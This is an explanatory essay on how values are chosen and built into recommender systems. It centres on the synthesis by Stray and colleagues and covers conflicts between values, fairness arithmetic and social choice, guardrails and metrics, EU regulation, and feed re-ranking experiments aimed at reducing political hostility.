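In their synthesis, Stray and colleagues listed 32 values, ranging from privacy to awe. One of them is diversity, which the Amsterdam researchers turned into five metrics. Stray and colleagues did not rank the values, and some conflict when a platform tries to follow them all.

### The authors and their employers

The preprint came out in July 2022 with 21 authors. The journal version, published in June 2024, added a 22nd, Chloe Bakalar of Meta. Between them, the authors knew about recommender design, AI alignment, law, journalism, psychology, political science and technology policy.

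The journal version lists nine authors at universities, eight at technology companies, two at the BBC and three at non-profits. Of those at technology companies, four worked at Meta, two at Spotify, and one each at Google and Adobe. Spandana Singh, one of the four at Meta, was at the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, when the preprint appeared.

The company authors had knowledge that was hard to get elsewhere. Stray and colleagues point out that the academic literature on recommenders is vast but documentation of commercial practice is scarce, so they relied partly on their own experience at several large platforms, which readers can't check. Staff of Meta, Google and Spotify were also helping to write a standard by which people might judge their employers. Because the list doesn't set priorities, it commits nobody to very much, though it does include entries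 that are awkward for those companies, such as accountability and transparency.

Some people asked Stray and colleagues why they wrote about values when harms seemed more urgent. They answered in the preprint that a designer who knows only what to avoid still doesn't know what to build. A news recommender that never shows anything false, for example, needs an objective to choose among thousands of true stories. The researchers also thought a list of harms would leave out the good a recommender might do.

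Lawmakers have mostly started from harms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess each year whether they spread illegal content, damage fundamental rights or enable manipulation. Stray and colleagues consider a focus on harms too narrow, partly because companies generally assess such risks after they have built the system. Still, a list of harms might have been easier to rank than a list of values, because people who can't agree on what a good feed looks like may agree that nobody should get death threats.

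### Making the list

Stray and colleagues began with four existing compilations: a survey of policy documents on AI ethics, the well-being indicators in IEEE 7010, another IEEE document on designing systems ethically, and a large user research project at the BBC. The BBC project matters most to whether the list represents ordinary people, because it was the only one of the four based on research with users. It was the work of Lianne Kerlin, who became one of the paper's authors.

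The Partnership on AI (PAI) then invited people from its member organizations to a workshop, and about 40 accepted. They discussed the draft list in small groups and suggested further reading. Stray and colleagues added every value that came up in the workshop transcripts, the suggested reading or a short survey afterwards, then merged and edited the entries over several rounds. The hardest part was finding the right level of detail between "do good", which is too vague to guide anyone, and a particular metric, which would suit only one kind of system.

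In the preprint, Stray and colleagues report that PAI first asked the 40 people to pick a type of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and rate how important each value was for it. The journal version doesn't mention these ratings, and the list has no scores. Even rough scores from 40 people might have shown whether the values that matter in a music service differ from those that matter in a news app.

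Neither version gives the workshop's date, but the evidence best fits some time in 2021. The workshop was probably separate from the September 2020 meeting described earlier, although PAI ran both and each had about 40 participants. Partnership on AI's *Content Targeting and Ranking*, a dated index of its posts, lists the report on the September meeting under January 2021. For the values workshop, Stray and colleagues cite a different post, Leibowicz, Sehat and colleagues (2021), *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement, We Have to Know*, which PAI published on 10 November 2021. The draft list that participants discussed also drew on the second IEEE document, which dates from 2021, although an earlier draft of that document may have been in circulation.

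### Six themes

Stray and colleagues grouped the entries as follows:

| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Usefulness; control; agency, autonomy and efficacy |
| Well-being | Well-being; connection; physical health; mental health; community and belonging; recognition; self-expression and authenticity; care, compassion and empathy; personal growth; inspiration and awe; entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | Privacy; freedom of expression; liberty; fairness, equality and equity; accessibility and inclusiveness; transparency and explainability; accountability |
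| Public discourse | Accuracy; diversity; knowledge and informativeness; civic engagement; tolerance and constructive discourse |
| Safety | Safety and security |
| Societal values | Progress; labour; tradition and history; environmental sustainability; duty |

Some entries are close in meaning. Control refers to a user's control over the feed, while agency refers to control over the rest of their life, which a recommender might increase by suggesting a course or a job. Other entries combine several requirements. Privacy covers what the system infers about a user, what it reveals to others directly, and what others can work out about the user from the recommendations they receive, as when a film suggested to one member of a household reveals what another has been watching.

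The number of entries in a theme is therefore a poor measure of its importance. If a company weighted all 32 entries equally, well-being would get 11/32, or 34%, of the total weight and safety would get 3%, simply because the authors divided well-being more finely.

The entries also overlap. Stray and colleagues note that many of them matter mainly because they serve more basic values. Bioethicists often treat respect for autonomy, doing good and justice as principles that need no further justification, and privacy, control and transparency seem to get much of their importance from those principles. A platform that counted transparency, control and agency separately might be counting autonomy three times.

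### Where the values conflict

Suppose a user asks for more dieting videos, but the platform can infer that she has an eating disorder, and research indicates that such videos are bad for people like her. Stray and colleagues ask whether the platform may refuse, or even must. Refusing would protect her health but reduce her control over the feed, and it would depend on an inference that might violate her privacy. The list includes health, control and privacy but gives no way to decide which should come first in this case.

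In that case the same person experiences both the benefits and the harms. More often they fall on different people. If a social network lets everyone say whatever they like, some users get more freedom of expression and others feel threatened. Recommendations can also affect people who have never used the service, for instance by sending crowds of visitors to a formerly obscure place. The visitors may be delighted, but measures of user satisfaction would miss the effects on the people who live there.

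Different groups can want different forms of the same value, and these can conflict. Listeners benefit from diversity because they tire of hearing the same kind of song, and companies have found that more variety usually raises satisfaction and engagement, up to a point. Little-known musicians need a diversity of artists, so that they get enough exposure to make staying on the service worthwhile. A playlist of stars from ten genres could give listeners variety without giving these musicians any exposure.

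Short-term and long-term interests can also conflict. An entertaining feed may satisfy someone tonight, while an informative one may benefit them more over a year and help democratic society. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who temporarily gave up social media, or set limits on their future screen time, later used social media less. This suggests that habit and weak self-control explain some of the earlier use. Personalized ranking may not be the cause, since the television research mentioned earlier found a similar lack of self-control among viewers of ordinary broadcasts.

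The same change can also have opposite effects in different places. In the American experiment mentioned earlier, people who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly less polarized. In a similar two-week experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a measure of ethnic polarization went up. The researchers suspected that participants had lost contact with other ethnic groups, whom some of them rarely met offline. Both experiments tested the whole platform, so they can't show what ranking contributed, but they suggest that a result about tolerance in one country may not hold in another.

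Stray and colleagues called the evidence on polarization mixed in their preprint and took a firmer position on ranking in the 2024 journal version. They still saw little evidence that filter bubbles were driving polarization, but they saw several lines of evidence that ranking for engagement made it worse by favouring divisive posts.

### Fairness to users and to the people being ranked

Fairness researchers had already developed a vocabulary for conflicts between groups. Michael Ekstrand, one of the synthesis's authors, had co-written an overview of their work, which distinguishes consumer fairness (how well a system serves different users) from provider fairness (how it distributes attention among the people whose work or property it ranks). Some systems need both. A home rental website, for example, might have to protect minority tenants looking for a flat and minority landlords looking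 for a tenant.

Consumer fairness matters because companies mostly judge recommenders by average performance. Suppose 80% of users rate their recommendations at 0.80 and the other 20% rate theirs at 0.50, for an average of 0.74. A new version raises the majority's rating to 0.84 and lowers the minority's to 0.45. The average rises to 0.76, so the company launches the new version, even though it makes recommendations worse for the people who already had the worse service. This can happen without any intent to discriminate, because a small or less active group gives the models less data to learn from.

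The company could satisfy a rule requiring equal scores by reducing the majority's score to 0.50, which would help no one. Stray and colleagues point out that improving recommendations for one user needn't make them worse for another, so consumer fairness may not require a trade-off between users. Often the better remedy is for engineers to spend more time on features the badly served group needs.

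Providers do compete, however, because each user has limited attention. People look at the top of a list far more than at the items below, which researchers call position bias, and this can turn a tiny difference in quality into a large difference in income. Suppose a music service recommends two songs to many similar listeners, with a predicted value of 0.80 for song A and 0.78 for song B, and the second place gets half the attention of the first. If A always comes first, it gets twice as much attention as B, although its predicted value is less than 3% higher.

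One common version of exposure fairness corrects this by giving each item attention in proportion to its value. Song A accounts for 0.80/(0.80 + 0.78) = 50.6% of the combined value, so it should get 50.6% of the attention. It gets two-thirds of the attention when it is first and one-third when it is second, so if it comes first in a fraction f of the lists, its share is 1/3 + f/3. That equals 50.6% when f is about 0.52, so the service should put A first in about 52% of the lists and B first in the rest.

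Listeners lose almost nothing this way. If value counts in full in first place and half in second, the lists are worth 1.19 with A first and 1.18 with B first, and the mixture loses about 0.4%. The rule still lets the better item always come first when the difference in value is large enough. If B were worth only 0.40, the rule would give A exactly the two-thirds share it gets by always coming first.

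This assumes that the predicted values, 0.80 and 0.78, are accurate. If the service underestimates new artists because it has little data about them, giving them attention in proportion to predicted value will preserve the mistake. Some definitions of fairness therefore set a social goal directly. For example, a recruitment site might have to show qualified men and qualified women to employers at the same rate. Spotify's goal of featuring less popular artists is another example. A company that sets such a goal has to justify the goal itself, because it is doing more than correcting an error in the ranking.

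### Adding up what people want

In economics, social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In the version Stray and colleagues describe, each stakeholder has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much that person would like it. The number may reflect only the recommendations that person receives, or also a wish that others be treated well. A social welfare function combines everyone's numbers into one, and the system adopts the policy with the highest expected value. The Borda count in the food charity's algorithm is a rule of this general kind.

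Take two users and two ways of ranking. Under policy A, the first user gets a utility of 10 and the second gets 2. Under policy B, they get 7 and 4:

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the utilities | 12 | 11 | A |
| Compare the worst-off users | 2 | 4 | B |
| Multiply the utilities | 20 | 28 | B |
| Give each user a vote | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Adding more users wouldn't make the rules pick the same policy. If 45% of a platform's users are like the first person and 55% are like the second, policy A has the higher average (5.60 against 5.35), but policy B wins the vote by 55% to 45%.

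The sum also assumes that a point means the same to both people. If the second user's points should count more than one and a half times as much as the first user's, B has the higher total instead. The click data cannot establish whether they should.

Some methods avoid part of this difficulty by looking for changes that are easier to defend. A policy is Pareto efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Requiring Pareto efficiency would rule out a policy that gave the two users 6 and 3, because B is better for both, but it wouldn't settle the choice between A and B. Stray and colleagues also describe a method by Mladenov and colleagues that accepts small losses for well-served users when they bring large gains for others. Under this method, a policy that gave 9 and 5, for a total of 14, would be an improvement on A. Methods of this sort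 for balancing stakeholders were not yet in practical use when the synthesis appeared in the journal.

Platforms already practise a form of social choice when they combine some people's votes and watch time to decide what others see. The formula they use determines whose behaviour counts and how much. Writing that formula as a social welfare function would at least make those decisions easier to debate.

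Stray and colleagues nevertheless give two reasons why no formula can settle such questions alone. One is that the numbers are hard to obtain. Formal methods require people to make many comparisons, which is tiring, and their choices may reflect addiction, pressure, ignorance or low expectations. A user who has had poor recommendations for years might rate policy A at 5 because she has never seen anything better. People can also exaggerate. If the second user claims that B is worth 6 to her instead of 4, B's total rises to 13 and it beats A. Creators have a similar incentive to claim that their work is relevant to as many people as possible.

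The other reason would remain even if everyone answered honestly. Somebody has to decide what the options are, who may vote on them, and which rights no majority can override. As Stray and colleagues put it, "There is more to democracy than voting systems." Suppose the first user enjoys policy A because it shows him posts that mock the second user. A platform might reasonably refuse to count that pleasure, however large it is, but adding utilities gives it no grounds to refuse, so the designers would have to bring in a right from outside the calculation.

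### Who was missing from the workshop

Twenty-nine of the participants described themselves in a survey before the workshop. Fourteen came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost everyone at the workshop was based in the United States. There was no separate category for ordinary users, or for musicians and video creators, whose incomes depend on ranking. Civil-society staff may have spoken for some ordinary users, and the BBC's research included users' views indirectly.

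Stray and colleagues expected the American bias and tried to offset it by reading more widely. They added a set of global "techno-moral virtues", the feminist ethic of care, and African philosophical traditions that emphasize the bonds between people. This probably made the list longer and less parochial. But reading about a tradition doesn't give the people who hold it a chance to correct misreadings or help decide which entries to merge.

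The preprint mentioned several societal values briefly under public discourse, and the journal version made them a sixth theme. It discusses them only briefly because values such as duty and tradition had not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in the workshop or the literature. Stray and colleagues say that the importance of these values varies considerably between cultures. If so, a lack of interest among people who nearly all lived in one country is weak evidence of how much the values matter elsewhere.

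Safety has only one entry, which raises a similar doubt. One of the paper's main examples is Myanmar, where the military used social media to spread hatred and disinformation about the Rohingya minority. People who lived through that might have wanted to divide safety as finely as the list divides well-being.

### What an unranked list can guide

A list like this is most useful for noticing values that designers might otherwise overlook. If it had existed by 2018, someone working on Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking, which aimed at connection, could have used it before launch to ask who was measuring accuracy and tolerance. That would have partly answered the complaint in the 2020 research agenda that designers notice only the problems they happen to see.

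The list would have helped less when Zuckerberg later had to weigh those interactions against the integrity team's plan to limit false content. It includes both connection and accuracy but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Its 32 values form 496 possible pairs, so a platform could defend almost any ranking by naming the values it serves. A platform that maximizes watch time could claim to serve entertainment, and probably usefulness as well.

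Stray and colleagues say they haven't provided a process for setting priorities among values, and they put this first among the field's open problems. They suggest that juries of users, or metrics that stakeholders design together, might help, but note that neither is well developed for recommenders. They also think it is too early for a general theory. This is a fair position for authors from so many fields and employers, who might never have agreed on an order, but it leaves the most contentious decisions to whoever runs the system.

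### Later sets of values

In *Project HERMES*, the Slovak research institute KInIT later tried to add the missing priorities. Its method begins by identifying every group a recommender might affect. The researchers sorted these groups into four categories by how strongly the system affects their values and how much influence they have over its design. In the workshops, the researchers gave priority to groups that are greatly affected but often go unheard. In the food charity's case, these would have included the people who ate the food.

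Participants then rated the values in a 31-item framework, inspired by the one in the synthesis, on a five-point scale, which produced a top ten for each group. These rankings are more useful to a designer than an unranked list because they can show, for example, that artists care about recognition and listeners don't. But they don't resolve the conflict between the groups. Both might put fairness in their top ten, with listeners meaning good recommendations for everyone and artists meaning a fair share of the attention. The ratings also don't show how people would trade one value against another. Someone who gives safety a 5 and free expression a 4 might still oppose demoting a borderline joke.

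The Alexandria library of 2025 is a set of values meant for re-ranking social media feeds, so it can only use values that can be measured in posts. A model can estimate whether a post is informative or tolerant, but it can't score a post for accountability or privacy, which depend on how the company behaves and handles people's data. Re-ranking can therefore serve only part of the list in the synthesis, however good the models become. Users who choose their own values can settle some of the conflicts within their own feeds, but a person attacked in a post can't make other users' feeds favor tolerance.

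## From a chosen value to a changed ranking

A company that has decided to favour tolerance, or any other value on the list, still has to change its software. Stray and colleagues divide this work into seven steps. The steps are an idealized version of current practice, so they have the advantage that companies are known to be able to carry them out.

The process starts after a value has been chosen. Stray and colleagues leave that choice open because there is no widely agreed way to involve everyone the system affects. A company could therefore follow the same seven steps to promote tolerance or to increase watch time.

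### Seven steps towards a more diverse news feed

Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that wants readers to understand several political perspectives, the deliberative goal discussed earlier. Its designers plan to recommend more diverse articles. This will help only if readers currently see too little diversity and seeing more makes them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues consider the evidence for these assumptions mixed.

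The first step is therefore to research unintended consequences. The team studies earlier attempts, including failed ones, to build tolerance by exposing groups to one another's views, and tests the idea on some of its own users. It looks especially for backfire effects, where people reject the unfamiliar views. It also needs good reason to expect that the change won't worsen other metrics by more than a set amount.

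Next the team develops a metric. Stray and colleagues want "productive" diversity, in which people disagree in ways that are ultimately constructive. Human raters answer questions about lists of articles, such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" A model learns from their answers to judge new lists. This standard is stricter than the Amsterdam representation metric, which doesn't measure how fairly an article states a view.

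In the third step, the team compares designs. It could leave the ranking alone and show related articles from other viewpoints below each story, or it could change the ranking. In this example, the team changes the ranking, so in the fourth step engineers add the model's prediction to it. They have to score whole lists, for the reasons given earlier.

Stray and colleagues call the fifth step "evaluate and advocate". The team tries the new ranking on stored data and then runs an A/B test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version and the others keep the old one. More diversity may lower engagement or a quality metric, or reduce some publishers' readership. People inside the company then negotiate over whether the added diversity is worth these losses.

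If the new ranking launches, the sixth step is to set guardrails so that later changes don't undo it. In the last step, the team monitors for bugs, changes in who uses the service, and signs that the model's output no longer matches human ratings. It should find out whether readers have become more tolerant, using surveys and close observation of what tolerance means to them. It should also ask whether the goal is still worth pursuing, which is the only point where the process returns to the choice of value.

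### When a guardrail stops a launch

A guardrail is a limit on how much a change may worsen a metric that the company wants to protect. Suppose the news service tests two versions of its diverse ranking. At present 40% of its lists count as constructively diverse. The company will accept a loss of up to 1% in articles read and up to 0.5% in readers' ratings of news quality:

| | Limit | Version A | Version B |
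|---|---|---|---|
| Constructively diverse lists (now 40%) | – | 52% | 60% |
| Articles read | −1% | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| Ratings of news quality | −0.5% | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| Decision | | Launch | Stop or negotiate |

Version B does more for diversity and slightly improves the quality ratings, but it breaks the limit on articles read. Its supporters would have to persuade the rest of the company to make an exception.

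The decision on version A also depends on the size of the test. If the margin of error is 0.3 percentage points, the true loss of reading is probably between 0.3% and 0.9%, which is within the limit. With a quarter as many users, the margin would double to 0.6 points and the true loss could be as high as 1.2%. A cautious company would then run a larger test before launching.

After the launch, the company adds a diversity guardrail that bars any later change from reducing the share of diverse lists by more than 1 percentage point. Another team then proposes a model that raises articles read by 0.8% but lowers the share of diverse lists from 52% to 49%. The model would have launched under the old rules, but the new guardrail blocks it.

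But a limit on each change is not enough. Ten changes that each lower the share by 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would lower it from 52% to 43%, almost back to where it started. The company also needs a floor, such as 51%, that applies no matter how many changes it makes.

Guardrails protect whatever a company already measures, usually engagement. Zuckerberg in effect applied a guardrail when he ruled out a safety measure that would have materially reduced "meaningful social interactions".

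### What makes a metric good

Every step after the second relies on the metric. Stray and colleagues say that a good one is valid, reliable, fair and legitimate.

A valid metric captures what it is supposed to capture. A company can check whether a metric looks plausible, covers all the relevant parts of the idea, agrees with accepted measures of the same thing, and adds information that the company's other metrics don't provide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* describes some validity problems found in classifiers prepared for its experiment. The nuance classifier responded mostly to the length of a comment, the severe toxicity classifier was nearly identical to the one for ordinary toxicity, and the profanity classifier flagged too many constructive comments. The researchers dropped all three from the rankings.

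A reliable metric gives similar results when someone repeats the measurement, another rater does it, or the survey question is worded differently. Agreement between raters can overstate reliability because some of it happens by chance. If two raters each approve 70% of lists at random, they will agree on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²), so 80% agreement is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

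Fairness requires the metric to mean the same thing for different groups, but reading time may not. Companies often check this by auditing their own systems across age groups and other categories.

Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected accept the metric and the way the company produced it. Readers might trust a metric designed by a panel of readers and reject one from the advertising department, even if both predict tolerance equally well. Publishing the method, allowing outside audits and involving stakeholders, as the food charity did, can all help.

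### Behaviour, surveys and labels

Companies can build metrics from three kinds of data:

| Source | Examples | Quantity | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Clicks, watch time, shares, thumbs-up | Vast | Habit, context and an item's position affect it as well as value |
| Surveys | "Worth your time" questions, satisfaction ratings | Small | Answers depend on wording, on who replies and on what sounds respectable |
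| Human labels | Paid raters' judgements, users' reports, editors' ratings | Limited and costly | Raters can be inconsistent or biased, and some of the work may harm their mental health |

Behavioural data is hard to interpret even when it is plentiful. The time people spend on an article, for instance, can vary a good deal depending on whether it was the first one they clicked in a list. Labels can express a judgement directly, as when editors at Sweden's public broadcaster rate each story for its importance, its public service value and how long it will stay relevant. But only services that publish professional work have professional editors, so a social network has to rely on paid raters and user reports.

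Evaluating the diverse news feed would require raters to judge whether a list is constructive, click data to check whether people still read it, and surveys, which are the only way to find out whether readers have come to think better of their opponents.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce any harm they find in the yearly risk assessments described earlier, such as harm to elections or public health. One way to do this is to change the recommender. The Act also requires yearly audits of whether platforms meet these duties. A US bill from 2022, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, proposed a similar system.

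A platform could use the seven steps to comply with regulation, for example by measuring how much hostile political content people see, setting a limit and monitoring it. Regulators would still have to decide how much is acceptable, and Stray and colleagues doubt that one set of metrics could suit every recommender. They also cite laws that apply during design, such as "privacy by design" requirements, and a German law that requires platforms to meet certain content diversity standards.

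Some of the Act's other rules are hard to translate into software. Platforms must disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders, but a real recommender has hundreds of interacting components that engineers constantly adjust, and most of the settings would mean nothing to a user or a regulator. Platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. EU law defines profiling to include the use of personal preferences and interests, so the rule might exclude even a chronological feed of accounts the user follows. Stray and colleagues suggest requiring an option that personalizes only by what users explicitly ask for.

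"Amplification", a term in several proposed laws, is more problematic. One definition divides a type of post's share of what people see by its share of all available posts. Suppose extreme posts make up 100 of 1,000 available posts, or 10%, and 20% of what people see. The amplification is 20/10 = 2. If extremists then publish another 900 posts, extreme posts make up 1,000 of 1,900, or 53%. Even if they rise to 30% of what people see, amplification falls to 30/53 = 0.57. Because this is below 1, the platform no longer counts as amplifying extreme posts, although people see more of them.

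Stray and colleagues also discuss a public change log, in which a platform would record the purpose of each ranking change, the data it relied on and what the engineers altered. The log would help outsiders judge motives as well as results. It would be especially useful for the fifth step, where a company decides which losses to accept, usually in private.

Outside audits have had limited success. A review of 62 academic audits of algorithms found only eight that examined recommenders. Several of those looked for echo chambers on Google News, Apple News or Facebook and did not find them. Some auditors have used automated accounts, which don't behave like people. Others have tracked real users, but struggled to separate the recommender's influence from what those users were looking for anyway. Stray and colleagues conclude that experiments on the platforms may be the only reliable way to measure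 a recommender's effects.

### The case for less hostile politics

Researchers have since run such experiments for one value, less hostility between political opponents. Stray had argued for this goal in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), from which the synthesis took its idea of productive disagreement. Because conflict is a normal part of democracy, he wanted recommenders to make it more constructive rather than suppress it or push everyone towards the same opinion.

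Showing people more opposing views can backfire if those views are expressed as insults, so Stray proposed selecting for civility as well as diversity. He also argued that nobody could know in advance what would work on a real platform, so companies should keep measuring how users feel about the other side and use those measurements to judge changes to the ranking.

The usual measure of affective polarization is the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the United States the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades.

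A Stanford group turned a chosen value into a changed ranking in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia and colleagues, 2023). A societal objective function is a measure from social science, rewritten so that a ranking system can use it. The group built a classifier for posts that express antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and used it to rank a fixed feed in a laboratory. The classifier agreed with trained annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, and the altered feed reduced polarization. But people may react differently to their own feeds than to a prepared one.

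### Re-ranking X for a week

Some of the same researchers then tested the idea on real feeds. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension rearranged each participant's feed as it loaded.

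A language model checked each political post for eight features, including support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased treatment of politicized facts. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the changes began, hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts participants saw and 10.6% of all posts they saw.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side. One moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each had its own control group. Participants spent three days with their normal feed and seven with the altered one, and 1,256 completed the study. The effects below are differences from the control groups, in points on 100-point scales except where marked:

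| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The opposite results in the two experiments are good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about opponents. Most participants (74.2%) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects were similar for both parties.

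The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree gain runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Oddly, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. Perhaps attacks from one's own side are unusually influential, or chance made one effect look too small or the other too large. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they probably faded quickly.

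Piccardi and colleagues concluded that any effect on engagement would be small, but their figures don't quite establish this. When hostile posts were moved down, participants reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group (a 38% fall), and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96% (a 16% fall). These differences may be due to chance, but a company that worries about half a percent of watch time would want a much larger test. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the journal version in *Science*, again reports that both changes in warmth were more than 2 degrees.

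### Five rankings during an election

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose overall results appear earlier, tested more rankings for longer. Its organizers, led by Stray, held a contest for new ranking algorithms with $60,000 in prizes, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Hadfield-Menell was one of the judges and Milli helped build a winning entry. The experiment used three entries from the contest and two rankings that the organizers chose themselves:

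- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if Jigsaw's classifiers found qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved items down for insults, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that defied expectations, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery.
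- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The second of these has the same form as the ranking functions described at the start. Its score was the bridging qualities minus half the toxicity and half a measure of persuasion. It moved items by an average of about 30% of the list's length.

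The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in seconds a day on a desktop computer. The experience index combines questions about whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.05):

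| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | All three platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −18 | +9 | −15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −22* | +29* | −4 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −27* | +21* | +4 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +4 | −30* | −18* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −23* | +11 | −2 |

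All five rankings moved polarization in the intended direction, but the study was too small to show that any ranking was better than the others. Only two had a clear effect. One of these was a Jigsaw ranking that Jigsaw had partly funded, which is a reason to replicate the result independently. Diverse Approval had the smallest effect, though its creators had not systematically checked whether the language model could predict what Democrats and Republicans would value.

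The clearest change across all five was a slight decline in people's experience, of 0.038 standard deviations. That estimate is about three times its standard error, while the estimate for polarization is only a little over twice its standard error. The organizers suggest that news about the other party may be unpleasant, or that posts from strangers displaced ones people cared about. They also had little chance to refine the rankings with users first, as a company would.

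*Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the study's public registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed mental health first among the main outcomes, but the rankings had no detectable effect on it. They also did not change support for political violence or empathy across party lines. Add News was meant to inform people, but it did not improve their scores on a quiz about recent headlines.

The sample also shrank, from 17,095 people who installed the extension to 9,386 who kept it for a week and 3,739 who answered the last survey. People left the control and treatment groups at similar rates, so the dropout probably did not create the effects. But it made the sample less representative of ordinary users, whom it already matched poorly because participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop.

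### Size, duration and cost

The organizers compare their 1.5-degree reduction in polarization with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X. But the earlier figure measures only warmth towards the other party, while theirs measures the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, roughly half of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so the comparable gain in warmth may be nearer 0.7 degrees. Whether that cooling counts as progress depends on the aim, and it does little for someone who wants people to treat their opponents better.

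The average gap in the study was about 40 degrees, so 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of it. On its own, the 1.5-degree result also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The organizers note that it would reverse about two and a half years of the national trend, but that comparison reflects how slowly the trend moves as much as how well the rankings work.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives three reasons to expect more from a platform that adopted such a ranking. The platform could change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. And politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently if constructive posts reached more people. An experiment on a few thousand scattered users can't test this last reason,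 but it is plausible because publishers and parties said they had responded to Facebook's ranking by becoming more negative.

The organizers also call the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. By contrast, they say, one-off measures such as a conversation or a quiz reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees but wear off. A company can leave a ranking in place indefinitely, but the study can't show that its effect lasts. The extension ran for six months, yet the final survey came about four months after the first two rankings began and about three months after the others. The published estimates combine that survey with one from just before the election, when some of the Facebook changes had been running for only about a week, so they don't show whether the effect was growing or fading. Nobody surveyed people again after their feeds returned to normal.

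The effect on engagement varied by platform. The overall changes in time given earlier (22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit and 19 more on X) seem to cover only the two Jigsaw rankings, because they almost exactly match the supplementary results for those two. A simple average of all five rankings would be about 17 seconds less on Facebook, 7 less on Reddit and 8 more on X.

Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site's desktop version, so even these small amounts matter. For Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which reduced polarization without clearly harming people's experience, the change was about −7% on Facebook and +16% on X. Under the 1% limit in the news example, X would launch it and Facebook would not. Across all three platforms the loss was 0.7%, which would pass, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 4% to a gain of nearly 3%, so a cautious company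 would ask for a larger test.
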